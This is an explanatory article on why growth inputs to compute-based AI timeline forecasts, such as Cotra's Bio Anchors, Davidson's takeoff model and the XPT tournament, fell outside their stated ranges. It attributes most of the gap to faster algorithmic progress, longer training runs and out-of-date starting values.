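# Why AI forecasting inputs fell outside their stated ranges

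## How AI forecasts use inputs and ranges, and when an input has missed

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability by extrapolating measurable quantities. Since 2020 the most influential forecasts have been based on compute, the amount of computation that developers use to train a model. Their inputs are how much money developers will spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar will buy, and how fast better methods will reduce the computation needed for a given result. Several of these inputs later came out well above what forecasters had allowed for, and there is more than one proposed explanation.

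Compute is an attractive basis for forecasts partly because it has mattered so much. In a 2022 guide to one of these forecasts, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, pointed out that many successful methods had existed for decades and only became competitive once researchers had more compute. Compute is also easy to count because, unlike data and algorithms, it has a standard unit. That unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

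### From dollars to effective compute

A forecaster multiplies three numbers and compares the product with a fourth:

physical compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is the compute that a base year's algorithms need to reach a given performance, divided by the compute that current algorithms need. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the FLOP, the gain doubles and each physical FLOP counts for twice as much as before. Effective compute is therefore the compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the base year's algorithms.

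Forecasters compare the available effective compute with the requirement, an estimate of the effective compute needed to train the system in question. That system is usually "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In its 2023 forecast, Epoch AI wrote the test as A × I × F > T, where A is the algorithmic gain, I the investment in a training run, F the FLOP per dollar and T the requirement. Such a system becomes affordable in the first year the inequality holds.

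This example uses invented growth rates. The largest training run in year 0 costs $10 million, and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP. The FLOP figure is the round number for 2020 in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post explaining the best-known compute forecast. Spending doubles every year, while FLOP per dollar and the algorithmic gain each double every two and a half years.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 |
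|---|---|---|
| Spending | $10 million | $320 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.28 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Algorithmic gain | 1 | 4 |
| Effective compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.12 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

If the requirement is 10²⁷ FLOP, year 5 falls short by about half, and the run becomes affordable after about five and a half years. Spending contributes one doubling a year and the other two inputs contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 1.8, and a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. If the algorithmic gain doubles every year instead, the total rises to 2.4 doublings a year and the date moves up by 1.4 years. A modest error in a growth rate matters more when the target is further away. With a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, which is nearer the middle of the published estimates, the same change moves the date up by about four years.

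### The forecasts

Bio Anchors, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, made this chain familiar. Cotra asked when the compute to train a transformative model would become affordable. To estimate how much compute that would take, she weighed six hypotheses about the computation needed to "train" a brain. According to Epoch AI's summary, their medians range from about 10²⁸ FLOP, for one human growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, for everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

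Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. He estimated that this would take a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. In his model, partial automation feeds back into investment and research, so the inputs grow faster as AI nears full automation. With his settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

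The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022. It collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate prediction, and 89 experts. Three of the questions came close to Cotra's inputs: the price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiment, and training efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model without changing its requirement, and got a median date of about 2090, some forty years later than with Cotra's own inputs.

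Epoch AI's 2023 forecast, the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute a language model would need before human judges had trouble telling its scientific writing from an expert's. It bases this estimate not on the brain but on a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. The default settings gave a median date of 2029.

Financial analysts forecast capital expenditure, or capex, which is the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. For AI, the most important capex is that of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center firms. It pays for far more than one training run, so it can't replace Cotra's spending input, but it does show how much hardware there will be to train on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats the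 investment itself as an implicit forecast by the firms that make it, but adds that fear of falling behind a competitor or a lack of equally attractive investments could produce the same spending.

### Growth rates, doubling times and halving times

Forecasters state growth in several units, which can make the same input look quite different. A yearly multiple of 1.4 means growth of 40 percent a year. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly multiple, or about two years for 1.4. Some papers use orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The table converts a few actual inputs, using the Cotra and XPT values as Hadshar compiled them.

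| Input | As stated | Yearly multiple | Doubling time of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training spending, Cotra, 2025–2040 | doubles every 2 years | 1.41 | 2 years |
| Training spending, XPT superforecasters, 2024–2050 | doubles every 8.4 years | 1.09 | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute, Cotra | halves every 2.5 years | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
| Price of compute, XPT superforecasters | halves every 4.1 years | 1.18 | 4.1 years |
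| Algorithmic progress in computer vision, Epoch AI | 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | 2.51 | 9 months |

When the price of a FLOP halves, FLOP per dollar doubles, so the halving time of the price equals the doubling time of FLOP per dollar. Faster progress means lower prices, so the optimistic end of a hardware price range is its low end. If a hardware input came out "above" the range, in the sense of faster progress, the price was below the lowest the forecaster had allowed.

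Hadshar inferred the XPT participants' growth rate from their median answers for 2024 and 2050, since they never stated one. The rate is an average over 26 years, so two or three years of fast growth cannot refute it on their own. They can still make a forecast much too low. If spending multiplies by 2.8 a year and the forecaster assumed 1.4, the forecast is too low by a factor of two after one year and 32 after five.

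### What a 90 percent range claims

A forecaster who gives a 90 percent range claims to be 90 percent sure that the true value lies inside it, usually with a 5 percent chance left on each side. If the forecaster is well calibrated, one result in ten should fall outside on average. A single miss is weak evidence of a mistake, because someone who gives ten independent 90 percent ranges has about a 65 percent chance of missing at least once. Several misses on the same side are harder to attribute to luck. With three independent inputs, the chance that two or more land above their 95th percentiles is under 1 percent, though inputs to an AI forecast are not really independent, since the same enthusiasm can raise several of them at once. The Direct Approach uses 80 percent ranges, so one result in five should fall outside.

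Each XPT participant gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile. Hadshar used the median of the participants' 5th percentiles as the bottom of the range and the median of their 95th percentiles as the top. At least half of the participants therefore gave a 95th percentile at or above the top of the range. A value slightly outside the range would have surprised the typical participant but still been well inside many others' ranges.

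Modelers use Monte Carlo simulation to turn ranges on inputs into a probability for a date. A computer draws a random value for each input, with more likely values drawn more often, then calculates effective compute year by year and records when it passes the requirement. It repeats this many times; Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes 10,000 draws from Davidson's model. The share of runs that have passed the requirement by a given year is the probability for that year. In the Direct Approach, that probability was 57 percent for 2030.

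A simulation draws input values from a probability curve, which the two end points of a range do not fully determine. For growth in training spending, Epoch AI at first used a bell curve centered on 62.7 percent a year with a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points, which puts the middle 80 percent of values between 34 and 91 percent. In October 2023 it changed the range to 146 to 246 percent because it had decided that the trend across all significant training runs was a better guide than the trend for the very largest. The two ranges do not overlap. The bottom of the new one is 3.7 standard deviations above the center of the old curve, so the earlier simulation would have drawn a value at least that high about once in 10,000 runs. Whether spending growth fell inside Epoch AI's range can therefore depend on which version of the range is used.

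### Ranges, scenarios and single values

Some modelers give low, middle and high scenarios without probabilities. For example, Cotra's best guess for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2025 was $1 billion, and her conservative figure was $300 million. An outcome beyond the highest scenario shows that the modeler didn't consider a wide enough range, but we can't tell how surprised the modeler should be, because the high scenario might have represented a one-in-five or a one-in-a-hundred chance.

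Scenarios can also be mistaken for probability ranges. Hadshar built a "most aggressive" case by simultaneously setting the XPT inputs for price, spending and algorithmic progress to their optimistic ends, and described this case and the matching conservative one as equivalent to a 90 percent range. That is fair for each input separately, but the resulting range of dates is probably too wide, because three independent inputs would all fall beyond their optimistic ends only about once in 8,000 times.

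Many of the inputs in Bio Anchors have no range. Cotra spread her estimate of the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude, but she entered single numbers for the halving time of compute prices and the doubling time of spending. For algorithmic progress, she chose one halving time for each hypothesis about the requirement, so the spread of 2 to 3.5 years across hypotheses is not an uncertainty range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought these single values made the model overconfident, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revived that criticism with hindsight in 2026.

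Cotra gave no range for these inputs, so none of them can be said to have fallen outside one. When she released the report, she called the quantitative estimates "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, and in the report itself she wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The model's calculations did not include the wide uncertainty that a generous reader could take these remarks to admit. The spread of dates it produced reflected doubt about the requirement and almost none about growth. The fair test for a point value is how far the observed value lay from it and how much the difference moves the final date.

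An input has missed when the observed value lies outside the stated range or, if the forecaster gave only a point estimate, far from that estimate. The observed value must measure the same thing as the input, and inputs that look alike can measure different things. For example, XPT participants forecast the retail price of a chip, while Cotra had in mind the price large companies pay, which she estimated was two to three times lower. Observed values are often estimates too, so an input that appears to miss narrowly may not have missed. Epoch AI's figure of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 started from what it called a "tentative guess" at the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

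### Proposed causes

Some forecasters started from old data, and so predicted future values that the world had already passed. Others fitted a growth rate to a few years of records, or to one narrow task, and assumed it applied more widely. Investment in AI rose steeply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and earlier spending trends no longer held. Many forecasters doubted the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger networks trained with more data and compute keep gaining general capability without new principles, so they saw little reason for anyone to pay for much larger training runs. Forecasts and demonstrations of what scaling could do may also have attracted money, and so helped cause the spending they predicted. Some of the quantities also changed meaning. For example, chips now do much of their arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits, so a FLOP in a recent figure can take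 less work than a FLOP in an older one.

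## Which inputs missed and how much each contributed

Most of the miss in Bio Anchors came from algorithmic progress and longer training runs. The investment boom is the most visible of these causes but explains little of the miss. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements of recent trends. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Crox's work in February 2026 to ask why Bio Anchors had put transformative AI so late. His comparison gives each input as a yearly multiple.

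| Yearly multiple | Cotra | Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Price-performance (FLOP per dollar) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Length of training runs | left out | left out | 1.5 |
| Physical compute | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 2.3 | 10.7 |

The physical compute row is the product of the three rows above it, and multiplying it by algorithmic progress gives the last row. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year. He probably took that figure from Epoch AI's physical compute row, which comes to 3.6, because Cotra's and Davidson's own inputs don't multiply to it. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original settings, which matches the table to within rounding, and about 12 for the updated ones. The right comparison for Cotra is therefore 2.4 against 10.7, a 4.5-fold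 gap per year that compounds to a factor of about 1,900 over five years.

### Dividing up the gap

The inputs multiply, so their errors do too, and comparing the differences between yearly multiples makes no sense. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each input's share of the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of Epoch AI's multiple to the forecaster's, divided by the logarithm of the whole gap. Algorithmic progress, for example, contributes ln(3.0 ÷ 1.3) = 0.84 out of a total of 1.51.

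| Input | Epoch AI ÷ Cotra | Logarithm | Share of Cotra's gap | Share of Davidson's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 2.31 | 0.84 | 55% | 54% |
| Length of training runs | 1.50 | 0.41 | 27% | 26% |
| Spending | 1.21 | 0.19 | 13% | 4% |
| Price-performance | 1.08 | 0.07 | 5% | 16% |
| All four | 4.53 | 1.51 | 100% | 100% |

The two small shares are unreliable because they depend on differences of a tenth or two between rounded numbers. The largest share is more robust. It uses a figure of 1.3, a rough average of the rates implied by Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, and using either end of that range instead keeps the share between 53 and 57 percent. Cotra based those halving times mainly on a single study of image recognition, then adjusted its result toward slower progress.

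### Longer training runs

The amount of compute in a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast each chip works and how long the run lasts:

physical compute = chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds

Leaving out run length amounts to assuming that it stays constant, but a factor that grows by half every year multiplies compute by 7.6 in five years. The omission probably looked harmless in 2020, and Alexander treats it as harmless. The error could arise without anyone misjudging a trend. Because the models had no setting for run length, a user who varied every available input would never have found it.

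The measured growth in training time depends on which models and years are included. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5, so the 1.5 in Alexander's table is at the top of the interval. Using 1.4 instead lowers the share from 27 to 23 percent. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of only 1.2-fold a year.

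This growth also has a limit. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods, so beyond a certain length, starting a new run is better than extending the old one. Epoch AI puts that point at about nine months and expects frontier developers to reach it around 2027. If run length then stops growing and no other source of growth replaces it, the 10.7 in the table drops to about 7.1. Growth of 1.5-fold a year from 2020 to 2027 comes to a factor of 17, which matters a lot for a forecast of 2027 but much less for a forecast of 2050.

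Whether run length should have its own row depends on what "spending" means. Renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much, so the cost of a training run already includes its length. Hadshar describes Cotra's input as the compute cost of the most expensive run. By that definition, Cotra's input included run length, but her growth rate for spending was too low to cover it.

Alexander's spending row appears to measure the quantity of hardware. Its growth factor of 1.7 accounts for 42 percent of physical compute growth on a logarithmic scale, close to the roughly 40 percent that Epoch AI attributes to hardware quantity among the top ten models. Multiplying his growth factors for hardware and run length gives 2.55, close to the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found in the cost of frontier training runs.

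If we combine the two rows, spending accounts for 40 percent of Cotra's gap, which is still less than algorithmic progress but no longer small.

### Why the investment boom explains so little

Even with the larger share, the boom that followed ChatGPT cannot explain the miss. Epoch AI derived its 2.4-fold rate from 45 frontier models, from Google's 2016 translation system to around Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Most of that period came before the boom could have affected a training run.

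The 1.4 in the table is Cotra's growth rate for spending from 2025 onward, and she expected spending to rise much faster before then. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, which at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar comes to about $1 million. Reaching the $1 billion run she forecast for 2025 would have taken growth of about fourfold a year. If anything, this was too fast, and Hadshar notes that in 2022 Cotra lowered her estimate of how likely a $1 billion run by 2025 was. So for the years we can check, she did not underestimate how much developers were willing to spend. The spending boom matters far more for forecasts of capex, which did not include a similar jump.

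The attribution is also limited because it compares rates that Cotra meant to apply for decades with rates that Epoch AI measured over a few years. If spending growth slows to 1.4-fold a year in the 2030s, her long-run figure will have been right.

### What the corrections do to the dates

An input's share of the gap in growth rates differs from its share of the error in the date. Alexander estimates that compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to a requirement of around 10³⁵. A rough calculation assumes that each growth rate stays constant from 2020, except that training runs stop getting longer in 2027.

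| Growth rates used | Year the requirement is met |
|---|---|
| All of Cotra's | 2052 |
| Epoch AI's price-performance, the rest Cotra's | 2050 |
| Growing run length, the rest Cotra's | 2049 |
| Epoch AI's spending, the rest Cotra's | 2046 |
| Epoch AI's algorithmic progress, the rest Cotra's | 2036 |
| All of Epoch AI's | 2033 |

The calculation leaves out Cotra's early jump in spending and her later slowdown, but it comes close to her published median of 2050. Together, the corrections move the forecast 19 years earlier, less than the 27-year total from making each one separately, because a faster rate leaves fewer years for the next correction to remove. Correcting run length, second in the attribution, moves the forecast only about three years. Correcting algorithmic progress alone accounts for most of the change, which supports Alexander's view that fixing this one input would have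 brought the forecast very close to current ones.

He doesn't discuss the ceiling Cotra put on the total gain from better algorithms, which was between two and five orders of magnitude depending on the hypothesis. For one of the middle hypotheses, she allowed three orders of magnitude and assumed that the compute needed would halve every two years, which reaches the ceiling in about 2040. Threefold yearly progress would reach the ceiling in a little over six years, with no further gains after that. For any date after 2040, the faster rate would therefore have made no difference unless she had also raised the ceiling. The 2036 date in the table assumes she would have raised it.

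Crox ran the corresponding test in Davidson's full model, which calculates algorithmic progress from research effort. Each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings in efficiency, so Crox raised the growth of research effort to 2.4-fold a year to get threefold progress. He also raised the growth of hardware spending. These changes moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

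That is much later than 2030, the date Alexander reports for the model with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox had also used a much lower compute requirement, and with both changes the model gave late 2028. He then averaged three scenarios, two of which allowed for growth to slow as training became too expensive, and got about 2030. He attributes about half of the total shift to the new growth rates.

### The dispute over the compute requirement

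Cotra's main mistake may have been the compute requirement rather than the growth inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method from the start, partly because he saw no reason to trust estimates based on brains and evolution. Hadshar warns that Cotra's model is very sensitive to the requirement, and that a low enough one would give short timelines even with the XPT's slow growth rates.

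Alexander replies that the errors in the requirement roughly canceled, because some of Cotra's hypotheses were far too high and others too low. Keeping only the one he finds most plausible, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result, so the result doesn't depend much on how she weighted the hypotheses. That middle hypothesis could still be wrong, since the same reasoning about brains produced all of them. Alexander suspects that each version of the brain estimate was off by at least a factor of ten, though he thinks an error of that size matters little over twelve orders of magnitude.

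How far an error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows. At Cotra's rates, effective compute takes 2.7 years to grow tenfold, so each order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by 2.7 years. At Epoch AI's rates, it moves the date by about a year. An error in the requirement therefore moves the date more in a model that already assumes too little growth, and the two errors compound.

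With Cotra's growth rates unchanged, the requirement would have to fall by more than seven orders of magnitude, to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, to move the rough calculation from 2052 to 2033. That is below the median of even her lowest hypothesis, which is based on a single human growing up. An error that large is possible, but it is an unlikely explanation when measurements already show that the other inputs grew faster than she assumed.

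The objection is stronger in Davidson's model. Crox cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and this change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, a larger shift than the new growth rates produced. It still moved the date about six years earlier when applied after the growth correction. The change in the requirement therefore mattered at least as much as the changes in the growth inputs in bringing Davidson's date to the late 2020s.

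The evidence for the cut is much weaker. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1 to 10 percent, and estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. He counted upward from that starting point using Davidson's assumption that going from 1 to 100 percent automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He called this the more debatable of his two changes and said the starting percentage was hard to ground in data.

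The estimate of the requirement may well have been far off, and was possibly the larger error for Davidson, but no one can yet count it as a miss because the true requirement will be known only when someone trains a system of the kind in question. Chips, prices and run lengths can already be checked against developers' records.

### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold rate that gives algorithmic progress its 55 percent share is itself an estimate, and more recent work points higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then fitted a line:

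capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the part of capability that compute doesn't explain, which they attribute to better algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

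If algorithms improve sixfold a year, algorithmic progress accounts for 69 percent of Cotra's gap. Run length's share falls to 18 percent, spending's to 9 percent and price-performance's to 3 percent. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms, whether or not they were the most capable, and found a rate of about ninefold a year. That rate would raise algorithmic progress's share to 74 percent.

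The uncertainty runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, and much of it comes from k. The first two LLaMA generations give rates of five and four, and the third gives twenty. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third rate but had no strong reason to exclude it. With a rate of four or five, the share is 63 to 67 percent. At the bottom of the range, algorithms would have improved more slowly than Cotra assumed, and physical compute would have to explain the entire miss.

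Counts of specific improvements give less support to the high figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites tests of five well-known refinements to language models, which together saved less than a factor of 1.5 in total, not per year. Other changes contributed more, but gains that small are hard to combine into a sixfold yearly improvement. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests higher figures, based on how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls. One commenter on it found yearly drops of 16- to 26-fold believable for benchmark scores, but argued that they overstate algorithmic progress.

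The estimate for growth in physical compute may also need revising upward. Alexander's table has 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. If we use Epoch's figure and keep algorithmic progress at threefold, the share of Cotra's gap due to algorithmic progress drops to 45 percent, and physical compute accounts for the larger part. If algorithmic progress is sixfold, its share is 60 percent.

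## Estimates that were out of date on the day they were made

A forecaster who extrapolates starts from the present value. If that value is wrong by some factor, every later value and both ends of the range are wrong by the same factor. This error doesn't compound as an error in a growth rate does, so it matters most for forecasts only a few years ahead. It is also the easiest kind of error to check, because the correct value already existed when the forecaster made the estimate.

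The clearest cases come from the XPT. Participants argued in writing, in teams, for about four months and summarized their arguments in a team rationale. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022. Of the 169 participants, only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each compute question, and only five to seven of those experts specialized in AI.

### The largest training run

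Participants forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, with a 90 percent range of $10 million to $70 million. Their median for 2030 was about $100 million, and their 95th percentile was $250 million.

Hadshar quotes the teams' rationales for these numbers. One team thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program of 2017, had cost roughly as much as PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022. Another team noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, when a run in 2021 would have needed $200 million to $1.5 billion to stay on trend, and concluded that costs had flattened out. But that trend was so steep, reaching $200 billion for a run by 2023 or 2024, that costs could fall far below it and still be growing fast.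 Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, published a few months after the tournament closed, put the growth at about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022.

The forecasters with lower estimates took a present cost and applied a modest multiplier. They pointed out that Meta and Google were cutting spending, that text data was running short, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. One team suspected that researchers had recently been spending to show off. The forecasters with higher estimates followed Cotra and asked what technology companies could afford.

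The multiplier was reasonable for 2024. Epoch AI originally estimated that spending on the very largest runs grew 63 percent a year. At that rate, $10 million in October 2022 becomes about $29 million by the end of 2024, not far from the superforecasters' median. The same growth from $43 million, an early estimate of what GPT-4 cost in 2022, gives about $130 million, well above the top of their range. So most of the error for 2024 came from the starting value. For later years the growth rate was low as well, since going from $35 million to $100 million in six years takes only 19 percent a year.

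The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion to a final median of $60 million for 2024, while the superforecasters moved up a little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially moved the other on the existential risks that were the tournament's main subject. On this question, however, discussion moved the experts away from the truth. With so few AI specialists among them, they may have had little basis for disputing a confident claim that costs were flat, though the samples are too small to establish why they moved.

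### Which runs broke the range

Whether a training run's cost fell outside the range depends on how one counts it. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used two main methods. One adds energy to the depreciation of chips the developer owns, and the other uses the price of renting the same chips in the cloud. The rental figures are about twice as high on average. The gap is much wider for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, partly because Google makes its own chips and outsiders have to guess what they cost to produce.

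| Training run | Estimated cost | Above the $35 million median? | Above the $70 million top of the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, owned chips | $40–50 million | yes | no |
| GPT-4, rented chips | $78 million | yes | yes |
| Gemini Ultra, owned chips | $30 million | no | no |
| Gemini Ultra, rented chips | $191 million | yes | yes |
| Largest run of 2024, as Anthropic's chief executive expected | about $1 billion | yes | yes |

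The last row is a remark by Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. This is an executive's unaudited expectation, but the largest run would fit inside the range only if his figure were 14 times too high. The measured trend also puts the largest run above the range. Cottier and colleagues give an interval for growth in the cost of frontier runs, and its lower end is twofold a year. Even at that rate, a $40 million run in August 2022 implies one of about $200 million by the end of 2024. The range for 2024 was therefore almost certainly too low, although GPT-4 alone doesn't prove it.

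### What GPT-4 had already cost

If GPT-4 cost $50 million, as Epoch AI then estimated, the superforecasters' median was "already substantially too small when it was made", Hadshar writes in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than two months before the tournament closed and three months before ChatGPT came out, so the boom that followed ChatGPT can't explain this part of the miss.

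The error is worse than a comparison of $35 million with $50 million suggests. Participants were forecasting the cost of the largest experiment by a certain date, and that record can only go up. Once someone had spent $43 million, every lower answer was impossible, yet the typical superforecaster put more than half of the probability there.

A forecast of no change from GPT-4's real cost would have done better. Individual participants also failed to beat a no-change rule across the 38 tournament questions scored so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. However, many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

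Some participants were unknowingly predicting things that had already happened. One team argued that GPT-4 would probably not be significantly larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier in 2022, because text data was in short supply. OpenAI may well have finished training GPT-4 by the time the team wrote this.

### Was the cost unknowable?

The obvious defense of these estimates is that nobody outside OpenAI knew they were out of date. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, which OpenAI withheld citing competition and safety. Every published cost for GPT-4 is an outsider's estimate. A reader commenting on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar's post giving a personal view of the forecasts, argued that the XPT numbers were low but "not ridiculous"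 for people writing before ChatGPT and before any serious information about GPT-4 was available.

This seems right about the exact figure. It would be unfair to expect a superforecaster in October 2022 to know that the record stood at $43 million and not $20 million. But the resolution criteria covered unreleased models, so participants needed a view on what companies were doing in private. In 2020, Cotra had guessed that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar, one of the largest that DeepMind had published. Applying the same multiple to $10 million puts the record at $20 million to $80 million before any growth, and that range covers nearly every estimate of GPT-4's cost.

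Hadshar couldn't tell whether the participants disagreed with Cotra about this, hadn't thought of it, or had misread the criteria. The full report on the tournament contains some evidence of misreading. Among the arguments for lower forecasts, the organizers list the possibility that the most expensive experiments aren't public, which is a reason to forecast lower only if unpublished runs don't count.

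Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had reviewed the XPT comparison, replied to the defense that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as compute, and that this was public at the time. He had at first overstated how low the forecasts for the 2030s were, but after correcting himself he still found even the 95th percentile for 2030 too low. The Microsoft deal shows that, before GPT-3 existed, OpenAI could already afford a run costing several times $70 million, though it doesn't show what any one run cost, since $500 million of compute can pay for years of experiments. When the current value is hidden and the people hiding it have that much to spend, it is sensible to raise the top of the range, and a top of $70 million left little room for what the participants couldn't see.

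### The price of computation

Secrecy doesn't explain the error on the second question, because chip prices are public. Participants forecast the lowest retail price per billion operations per second for a widely used processor. Converted to FLOP per dollar, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷, with a range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's estimate for the best chip on the market a year earlier, in 2023, was 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times the median and almost three times the optimistic end of the range.

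The size of this gap is open to doubt. Converting a chip's price into FLOP per dollar requires an assumption about how long the chip will run, and the two figures may not count the same kind of FLOP. The participants' own notes are better evidence. One team recorded that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and concluded that its forecast was wrong at every date and percentile. Many of them had relied on an out-of-date Wikipedia article and predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those chip makers had already achieved. The organizers had cited that article in the question's description, so the participants were not solely to blame. Still, a more careful record appeared the same year in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers the graphics chips (GPUs) used for most AI training.

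The teams also gave reasons to expect slow progress: Moore's law was faltering, a war over Taiwan could disrupt supply, and the rare materials in chips have other uses. These reasons might justify a pessimistic forecast for 2050, but they can't justify a 2024 estimate that was higher than prices already available on the market.

A stale starting value also makes the growth rate hard to interpret. The superforecasters' halving time of 4.1 years implies about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar in 2050. Starting from Epoch AI's figure for 2023, the cost of compute would only have to halve about every 7.2 years to reach that level by 2050. The superforecasters probably didn't expect progress that slow. More likely, they applied the growth rate they had in mind to the wrong starting value, which made their 2050 forecast too low as well.

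The third compute question, on training efficiency for ImageNet, has the same error on a smaller scale. The latest available measurement, from May 2019, was a 44-fold improvement over a 2012 model. One team treated this measurement as newer than it was, extending the trend over "the 4 years from 2020 to 2024", and got 382. The end of 2024 was more than five and a half years after the measurement, and extending the trend over that full period gives about 900.

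### Cotra's corrections

Cotra found similar errors in her own work. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), she corrected her 2020 estimate of hardware prices in three ways.

- She had used Nvidia's V100 as her reference chip. It came out in 2018, and its successor, the A100, delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar.
- She had used the rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour, when large companies pay two to three times less.
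- She had assumed that developers use about a third of a chip's theoretical speed. By 2022 they were getting about half, an improvement of 1.5 times.

Multiplied together, these come to a factor of 6 to 13.5. Her forecast for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a factor of 9.5.

Only the first two were mistakes about the present. Utilization of one third was normal in 2020, and developers improved on it afterward. The rental price was current but applied to the wrong buyer. The choice of chip is the most curious of the three, because Cotra knew about the A100. Her 2020 report cited a technical advisor who told her it was substantially more powerful than the V100, and she took this as a sign that prices might be falling faster than recent data suggested. She accounted for the A100 in her growth rate but still based her starting point on the V100.

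At the growth rates she used, growth in effective compute makes up a factor of 9.5 in about two and a half years, a small part of the ten years by which she moved her median forward in the same update. The superforecasters' price error was of similar size, but their question had a deadline two years away, too soon for growth to make up the difference.

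## Ranges fitted to short or narrow records

The largest miss in Bio Anchors was in algorithmic progress, and out-of-date starting values can't explain it. Cotra took the growth rate mainly from a record of six image classifiers. A straight line fits those six points very well, but it was a poor guide to progress in large language models, and she couldn't have learned this from the statistics of the fit.

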